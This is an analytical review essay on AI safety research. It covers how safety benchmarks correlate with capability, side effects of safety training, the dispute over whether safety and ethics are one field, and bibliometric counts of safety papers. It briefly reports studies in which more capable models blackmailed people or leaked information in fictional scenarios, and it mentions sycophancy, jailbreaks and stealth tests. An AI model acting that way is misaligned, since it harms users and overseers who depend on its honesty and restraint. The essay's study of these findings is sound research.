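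| Area | Closely tracks capability | Low or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (82.2%) | MACHIAVELLI (−49.9%), avoiding sycophancy (−66.8%) |
| Bias | BBQ questions with a stated answer (76.8%) | BBQ questions without one (−37.3%), CrowS-Pairs (28.5%), Discrim-Eval (33.2%) |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (81.2%) | None tested |
| Robustness in language | ANLI (81.5%), AdvGLUE (65.5%) | Human-written jailbreaks (−31.4%), computed jailbreaks (−28.4%) |
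| Robustness in images | ImageNet-A (97.9%) | Computed pixel changes (−41.8%) |
| Lack of dangerous knowledge | None tested | Biology (−87.5%) |

(Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The image results use accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, as the measure of capability.)

Scores on benchmarks under one heading can move in opposite directions as models improve. In robustness, better classifiers got more of ImageNet-A's hard natural photographs right but did somewhat worse against pixel changes computed to fool them. In machine ethics, more capable models knew more about everyday morality but behaved no better in MACHIAVELLI's stories, which fits the 2021 warning about sociopaths.

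The Brier score for calibration tracked accuracy closely because it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(P_c − c)²] + E[P_c(1 − P_c)],

where c is the model's confidence and P_c is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident scores 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The second model wins, since lower is better, although only the first is calibrated.

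These results are awkward for the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and Mazeika had wanted safety research to avoid simply making models more capable. Most of the bias benchmarks meet that criterion, but ETHICS, which Hendrycks helped create, does not. Fairness researchers can't assume that more capable models will solve their problem. However, the original agendas left fairness out for other reasons, and a low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that bias research reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

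### Objections and newer models

Some of the researchers concluded in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve and leave the others to capability researchers.

A commenter objected that the correlations depend on which models are in the sample. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have had more safety research to use, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for biology could become positive without any change to the test. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations were not evidence of causation and might not hold for future models, but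 defended them as a practical starting point.

A high correlation is also a weak reason to drop a benchmark. Even at 82%, differences in capability rank account for only about two-thirds of the variation in safety rank (0.82² ≈ 0.67). And a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. A hospital needs to know whether its chatbot repeats medical myths, even if the next model will repeat fewer. The post partly allows for this, since it exempts "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold, and criticises only those on which researchers compete for higher scores. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test marked by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero.

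Researchers could avoid the problem by testing the same model before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues recognise this but doubt that people will keep doing it. Early researchers on image corruption used measures that controlled for capability, but later ones gradually moved away from them.

Studies of newer models partly support both sides. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' tendency to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and scores on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. A model can therefore please its users without being much safer. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.621 between LMArena scores and general capability.

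Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell dangerous records of agent behaviour from harmless ones. Average accuracy on the two kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. With only the first nine models, the second correlation had been 0.85, which strongly supports the commenter's point about samples.

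In the same study, more capable models completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between capability and safety). Across 40 models, the correlation between capability and safety weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to show a real change. Wang and colleagues call their whole analysis exploratory.

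The largest of these studies suggests that even the narrower word "safety" covers several properties. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for underlying traits in the 134 models with complete scores. One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. They named these three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

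General ability looks more like a single trait. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between capability benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. A single capability score is therefore easier to defend than a single safety score. The names of the safety traits are less reliable, because one of the two benchmarks behind "truthfulness" tests whether models refuse harmful requests. None of the eight benchmarks was designed to test fairness or privacy, so the study can't show how those relate to the other traits.

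### What safety training does to the other properties

Correlations between models do not show how safety training changes a single model. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher on human preference, yet training on preferences can make a given model less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a loss a "safety tax" and traces the idea to image classifiers that lost accuracy through adversarial training. In one study it covers, researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. Combining the parameters of different models has reduced the loss.

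Preference training does not reliably improve the other properties either. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) examined its effects on toxicity, stereotypes, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy, and found that it often made them worse. The training data expressed general preferences, so data chosen for each property might still improve it.

Adapting a model to a new task can undo earlier work on safety and fairness. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) studied methods that adapt a language model by training only a small part of it. Some of them reduced one kind of bias and increased another. Adapting models to coding mostly lowered both safety and fairness, even though nothing in the training was meant to be harmful. A hospital that adapts a model to its own notes would have to test the model's safety and fairness again.

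Safety training can improve one measure of fairness while making another worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after the training that aligned it with human preferences. Explicit bias about Black people fell from 49.6% of answers to 8.13%. But the aligned version was more biased in a test of implicit bias, which required the model to match the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant words. The paper attributes this to the aligned model treating the two words as colours, rather than as possible references to race, when the context was ambiguous. The aligned model showed less implicit bias when the test used names associated with each race instead.

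## The dispute over whether safety and ethics are one field

Researchers disagree about whether work on bias and work on preventing catastrophes belong in the same field, even though safety training can affect a model's fairness. Some want one field for every harm from AI, and others want a separate field for catastrophes. Some critics on the ethics side object to the word "safety".

### The case for one field

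In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest view, which they call the Safety Conception. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Correcting the health-cost algorithm would count as safety research, and so would stopping a language model from explaining how to grow a virus.

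Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often don't follow it. They describe two trends that conflict with it. One is the Catastrophic Conception, the view that AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Their evidence includes the 2021 agenda's emphasis on long-term and rare, severe risks. The other is the Engineering Conception, the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and uses its methods, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each is. This second view would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license the training of large models.

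They judge each definition by whether it explains why the central projects of AI safety belong together and whether using it would help reduce harm.

On the first test, anomaly detection and the philosophy of power-seeking share no methods, but both aim to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception fits the field's own work less well, because most researchers who work on attacks, interpretability and preference training run experiments on current models and study problems that also cause ordinary harm. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. The same remedy may not work for both, though, as the limits of filtering training data show.

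For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and expert advisers only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second also limits itself to future catastrophes, and the third to engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first community would prevent the most harm because the others rule out some useful work in advance.

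They also object to who counts as a safety researcher under the Catastrophic Conception. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a present-day model, and only one writes that the result will apply to far more powerful systems. Under this conception, only that team has done safety research, although both made the same contribution. Researchers who already accept the Catastrophic Conception are the most likely to add such a claim.

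Work on catastrophes might lose priority in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, which they suspect it would not.

The comparison of the three communities is close to true by definition. A community that always picked the most effective projects would do at least as well as one limited to certain kinds of project, but people can't identify the most effective projects just by defining the field more broadly. Suppose one project would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, saving 10 lives on average, and another would certainly prevent five deaths from biased triage. The first looks better, but if the true reduction is 1 in a million, it saves only one life on average. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so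 people in a single field would still disagree about priorities.

Some of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They cite the 2016 agenda and CSET as accepting something like the Safety Conception, but both define safety in terms of unintended behaviour, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Their Engineering Conception may also exclude less than they think. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long studied technology together with the people and institutions around it, as Raji and Dobbe did with the car crashes.

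Even the Safety Conception leaves out part of AI ethics, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. If a hospital's model wrongly denies a patient a bed, changing the model to prevent similar errors is safety research, but giving the patient an explanation and a way to appeal may not be, because the main purpose can be justice for someone already harmed. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others also fall largely outside the definition.

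Their practical proposals don't depend on settling the definition. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and AI companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also suggest that researchers on deceptive AI learn from work on misinformation, and that funders support projects that don't mention catastrophes.

### The case for a narrower field

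Eliezer Yudkowsky wants different names for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and the project of making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, made a milder argument for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

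Albergotti, a technology editor, compares AI safety with the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects employees from physical harm. He thinks OSHA would do its job badly if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. The comparison supports dividing up the work, but only if somebody does the rest of it. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination at work. If an AI safety institute leaves out bias as a different problem, another body needs to handle it.

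Yudkowsky's argument is also more about goals than methods. Extinction and unfair loans are different problems, but a single technique, such as a defence against prompt injection, can sometimes help with both catastrophic and everyday harms. Separate names for safety and ethics do no harm here as long as researchers in each read the other's papers.

Another argument for a narrow field is political. An attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting worried that a broad definition would combine content moderation, which is inherently political, with protection against bioweapons, and that "AI safety" might then come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Albergotti agreed that this would make both kinds of work less likely to succeed.

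Later events support only part of this prediction. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July the White House told NIST to take diversity, equity and inclusion out of its framework. Politics did threaten the broad definition, but work on bias lost support while both governments continued to work on severe risks from AI.

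The two sides also disagree about who changed the meaning of the term. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who study bias were broadening it to defeat efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that the first researchers to work on safe algorithms had used a broad definition, and that the British institute had narrowed it in 2023.

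Both positions have some historical support. The 2016 agenda used "AI safety" for accidents and left fairness out of scope. But according to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the 2022 *Blueprint* covered discrimination under its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems". The *Blueprint* also has a separate principle on algorithmic discrimination, so even Nelson's own document did not cover the topic under safety alone.

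### Objections from AI ethics

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). The letter had cited their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models.

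They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected to its focus on imagined "powerful digital minds". They wrote that it ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the use of people's work without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted rules that made companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, immigrants and artists, to have a say.

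Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the claim that money, talent and attention are limited, so a focus on unlikely future disasters takes them away from people AI is harming now. They use "deferred justice" to describe making fairness wait until the speculative risks are gone.

The evidence on public attention goes against this argument. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. The experiments did not test what funders or governments do, and a grant-maker with a fixed budget has to choose which work to fund.

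Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Nelson noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. The timing shows that a company can spend more on "safety" while spending less on protecting its present users. It doesn't show that spending on safety caused the cuts, which companies may have made simply to save money.

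Another objection is that the safety label imposes one group's priorities on everyone. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Lazar and Nelson argued that the usual technical agenda was inadequate, though they did not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI. They held that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the society that uses it, could limit both present and possible dangers. For example, even if a hospital's model obeys its instructions perfectly, technical tests of the model don't show whether patients had any say in those instructions.

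Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, is wary of even a broad definition of safety. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, said that governments had to address the full range of AI risks, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen objected that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI". His worry is reasonable, because a hospital that asks only whether a triage model is safe may never ask whether it should use one.

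Some engineers have the opposite complaint, that calls for justice or inclusivity can be hard to turn into a change to a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". It is true of some recommendations, but not of AI ethics in general, since equalised odds and group DRO are precise enough to program. Vague goals are also common in safety research, where corrigibility, for example, is no easier to express as a formula than justice.

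### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the separation between the two groups. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only one set of keywords counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both counted as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and studied the co-author links among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two.

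The study found that 83.1% of these links stayed within one group, and describes them as links between people who work exclusively on either safety or ethics. But it also classes 51% of the authors as mixed, so the result depends on how it counted their links, which it doesn't explain.

Their other figures allow an inference. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics authors is 68.2%. Suppose there are 1,000 links and only two groups:

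| Link | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety–safety | 469 |
| Ethics–ethics | 362 |
| Safety–ethics | 169 |

The safety share is then 469/(469 + 169) = 73.5%, the ethics share is 362/(362 + 169) = 68.2%, and the total within groups is 831 in 1,000, or 83.1%. These match all three published figures, so Roytburg and Miller probably counted only two groups. They can't have done this by leaving out the mixed authors, because someone whose papers are all pure safety can't share a paper with someone whose papers are all pure ethics, and the groups would have no links. They most likely assigned each mixed author to one side. A researcher with three papers on jailbreaks and two on fairness would then count as a safety author, and her links to other safety authors would count as evidence of separation.

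Some separation almost certainly exists. If the same links had formed without regard to group, only about 51% would have fallen within a group. But the method exaggerates the separation, because Roytburg and Miller took the links and the labels from the same papers. Two people who have only ever published together always get the same label, whatever their interests. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors. This removes the effect from the shuffled baseline, so the test can't correct for it. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

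The keywords also introduce errors. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a fairness paper that mentions either may count as mixed. "Machine ethics" is on the ethics list, although the 2021 agenda included it in ML safety.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two authors, counting each co-authorship link as one step. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

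| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller take this as confirmation of a schism. But pairs of ethics authors are connected even less often, at 15.0%, so much of the pattern arises because ethics authors are scattered among small groups while safety authors are closely connected. At seven steps, the gap between safety–ethics pairs and the average for safety–safety and ethics–ethics pairs is only one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

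Their claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people needs similar caution. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) When the labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, because most shortest paths in this network run through a few prolific authors, whichever two groups they connect.

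Removing the 400 best-connected authors gives stronger evidence. The share of links within a group then rises from 83.1% to 90.7%, so prolific researchers do seem to account for many of the links between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the divide affects policy, and write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. This criticism fits the 2026 edition better than the January 2025 edition they cite, which still had a section on bias.

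### How often papers discuss the other field

Researchers can use each other's ideas without writing papers together, so in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers. The ethics half came from AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on AI ethics. The safety half extended the collection they assembled for *AI Safety for Everyone* and included preprints from safety laboratories.

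A language model scored each available paper from 1 to 4 for engagement and for integration. Engagement is how much the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how much it treats the two fields' concerns as connected. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
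| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Ethics papers made up 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, while safety papers made up 38 of the 59 that tried to bridge the fields.

"Disengagement" is a misleading label for most of these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from omission. A paper on how to stop pixel changes from fooling an image classifier has little reason to discuss AI ethics. A paper can also present a method that serves both fields, such as group DRO, without mentioning how the fields relate. The figure therefore measures how rarely researchers write about the divide and doesn't show how often their methods overlap.

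The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

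About 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with learning from preferences, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each topic. None worked on robustness to attack, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. Nearly half discussed discrimination and related harms as a risk, but papers that engaged with the other field were, if anything, less likely than disengaged papers to offer methods for making systems fairer.

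People who write about both fields mostly discuss values and governance, but some of the clearest technical connections, such as group DRO, are in robustness research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how safeguards from the two fields affect each other. They cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic text had made models biased against marginalised groups.

### A shared conference

A workshop at Stanford brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. The university's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that Lazar argued there that a goal such as "safety" requires deep technical work and an equally good understanding of power and incentives in society. Stanford Ethics in Society noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a lot about the harms. Gebru and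 her co-authors had made a similar complaint about the 2023 letter.

The most ambitious attempt at a permanent venue is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2015 research priorities, helped found the association, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel there on human rights and democratic values.

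IASEAI lists 58 items in the proceedings of the second conference, published in July 2026. They include a test by Victoria Krakovna, Rohin Shah and others of whether advanced models can act stealthily, and a proposed treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Other papers cover bias in images and text, privacy, companies' environmental claims and support for people with mental illness. Few earlier venues had published such a mixture, which also includes Roytburg and Miller's study.

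Two groups can publish in one volume without discussing each other's work, a pattern Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. Roytburg and Miller note that even IASEAI's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They also suggest shared benchmarks, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Their study of twelve venues doesn't include IASEAI, so their figures can't show whether people who meet there go on to write papers together.

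## What machine learning researchers published

Counts of AI safety papers range from 80 to about 30,000, depending on the organisations and years covered and the definition of safety. The field is large and was already growing fast before ChatGPT if the definition includes research on bias, but it is small and began growing fast in 2024 if the definition centres on advanced models and misaligned goals.

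### What counts as a safety paper

About 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared from 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI research, according to *The state of global AI safety research* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET. Output grew by 315% over the period. The average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

ETO counts research as AI safety research if it focuses on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. It assumes that developers don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates is therefore failing at its intended function, so research on correcting it counts as safety research.

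ETO also counts robustness, explainability and alignment. It excludes most privacy research, as well as the use of AI to detect intruders in computer networks, which is one of the main projects under systemic safety. Only some machine ethics research counts, since ETO would include a method for making a system follow utilitarian values but probably not an argument that utilitarianism is correct. ETO also excludes research agendas, so under its rules the 30,000 articles should include neither the 2016 agenda nor the 2021 one.

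To apply this definition, CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then chose simple rules, such as keyword matches, that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It used these rules to roughly label many more articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its collection. ETO presents the totals as estimates.

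Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* included only research that was motivated by the safety of transformative AI and contained substantial material on it. In a discussion of the database, one of the compilers called Hendrycks's papers good but "very borderline", because the compiler expected that people would do such work even if nobody worried about transformative AI. By this definition, much of the robustness research that the 2021 agenda asked for would not count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection to judging research by its stated motive also applies to this definition.

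The narrowest counts cover a few organisations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, counted only papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. It found 80 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that falls in between, with close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler started from about 350 known safety papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models keep those that were clearly about safety. This method finds papers that no keyword search would find, but it tends to miss subjects that are missing from the original list. A paper on biased hiring software mostly cites other papers on bias, so it would rarely cite three of the 350 unless the list already covered bias.

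### Clusters of citations

Citations can also show how the research divides into subjects. CSET's Map of Science uses an algorithm to group papers that have many citation links to each other and few to papers outside the group.

Suppose ten papers on fooling image classifiers cite one another 30 times, ten papers on biased hiring software also cite one another 30 times, and only two citations connect the two sets. The algorithm would put each set in its own cluster. Each paper can belong to only one cluster, so a new paper on group DRO that cited six papers from the first set and four from the second would probably join the first. Clustering by citations is therefore good for finding related papers that use different words, but it hides the fact that some papers belong to two subjects.

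Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used the map to study robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods for learning a goal from people instead of writing it down). They took the three areas partly from DeepMind's 2018 scheme. They first found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used terms such as "adversarial example" or "human feedback" and at least half were about AI. They kept 13 after reading titles, then read a sample of abstracts and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

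| Area | Clusters | Papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Adversarial examples; poisoned data and backdoors; testing and verification |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Explaining neural networks; extracting rules from them |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots that learn from demonstrations or feedback |

The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters mostly about AI. The total is lower than ETO's partly because Toner and Acharya did not look for papers on fairness. One cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, contained 72% of the robustness papers. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige might have drawn people away from related problems. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly complained that researchers neglected attacks a defender hasn't foreseen. Toner and Acharya also found that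 reward learning fit awkwardly with safety, because much of the work seemed to aim at making robots more responsive to their users.

A year later, Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, did a similar study for trustworthy AI. They searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms based on NIST's framework, such as "fairness", "privacy" and "safety". They found 322,209 papers, or 14% of all AI papers, but many had nothing to do with trustworthy AI. A paper about a program that checks whether cyclists are wearing helmets, for example, uses "safety" in a different sense. So they looked for clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the terms, and found 18.

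"Reliability" appeared in AI papers from 15,103 clusters, "safety" in 9,120 and "robustness" in 8,758, compared with 2,620 for "privacy", 958 for "fairness" and 608 for "accountability". Toney and Probasco concluded that researchers across AI use the most widespread terms as general measures of quality, while privacy and fairness are specialist subjects. If so, calling a method "robust" is weak evidence that a paper studies robustness, whereas a paper with "fairness" in its abstract is more likely to be about fairness.

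Six of the 18 clusters were about attacks, including attempts to fool face and iris recognition. Four were mainly about privacy, one was about algorithmic fairness, and another was about gender bias in how programs represent words. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years, almost the same as its total for AI safety, though it noted that the two definitions only partly overlap.

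The two cluster studies overlap on robustness and part of interpretability. CSET rebuilt its map between the two studies, but each of Toner and Acharya's eight clusters has a closest match in the new version. Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters include the matches for all three robustness clusters and the larger interpretability cluster, but none of those for the reward-learning clusters. Researchers under both labels were therefore attacking, testing and explaining neural networks, while "AI safety" also covered learning from people and "trustworthy AI" also covered privacy and fairness.

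### A review of 383 papers

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research papers to find out whether safety research is mainly about existential risk, as public debate often suggests. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including the 2015 priorities, the 2016 agenda and the ETHICS benchmark. They kept 383 that gave the need for safe AI as a motive and were useful beyond one narrow application.

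They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring
3. wrongly specified systems
4. lack of control over what a system pursues
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. changing distributions
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

The few papers that dealt directly with existential risk were in the last group. The most common contribution was an algorithm with experimental tests, and purely philosophical papers were the least common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is broad and continues older work on keeping technology safe in fields such as aviation engineering.

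The sample supports this conclusion only in part. A search for "robust" will return many papers on noisy data, so the choice of search terms partly determined which risk ranked first. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, peer-reviewed databases also leave out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. They did not search for "fair" or "bias", so the review can't show how much fairness research there is.

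In a later study of the divide between safety and ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers, mostly from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, to the original 383. Adding these papers changed the most common risk from noise to wrongly specified systems, which included overfitting and flawed benchmarks. In the ethics collection, discrimination and related harms were by far the most common.

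The same study found seven concerns in both collections, among them interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, distribution shift and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often approached these differently. On distribution shift, for example, safety researchers studied whether a model's performance would fall, while ethics researchers studied whether the model would stay fair. The wording of the two collections also became more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of this. One person assigned all the categories, using only titles and abstracts.

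### The conference papers of 2019 to 2026

None of these counts covers the years after ChatGPT's release at the conferences where ML researchers most want to publish. In 2026 a team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Based on the title and abstract, the model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety, with an emphasis on frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

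| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold from 2019 to 2026. The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, so safety's share rose 25-fold. The share is the better measure of interest, but its growth is sensitive to small counting errors because the model found only nine safety papers in 2019. If it missed another nine that year, the share rose only 12- or 13-fold. From 2022, when there were 48 safety papers, to 2026, the share rose almost ninefold.

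Mistaken inclusions can't explain much of this growth unless they became more common. Even if all nine papers from 2019 were errors, the model would have wrongly included one in 300 of the papers it checked. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers from 2026 would be errors. But the rate may have risen, because ordinary papers on language models now often mention alignment or harmful outputs in their abstracts.

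The model also sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 categories. Interpretability was the largest with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Tests for dangerous capabilities had 55 papers, monitoring had 53, and scheming and deception had 34. Some subjects that safety researchers often discuss had very few papers. AI control, or using models safely even if they are working against their users, had nine, and biological risk had three.

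Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the organisations usually associated with AI safety. The team searched the full texts for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found a connection in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. The share with a connection fell from five of the nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026, or 16%. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of such connections, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

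Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy was credited in the most papers, 120, though that is only about 5% of the safety papers. The next largest was credited in 10.

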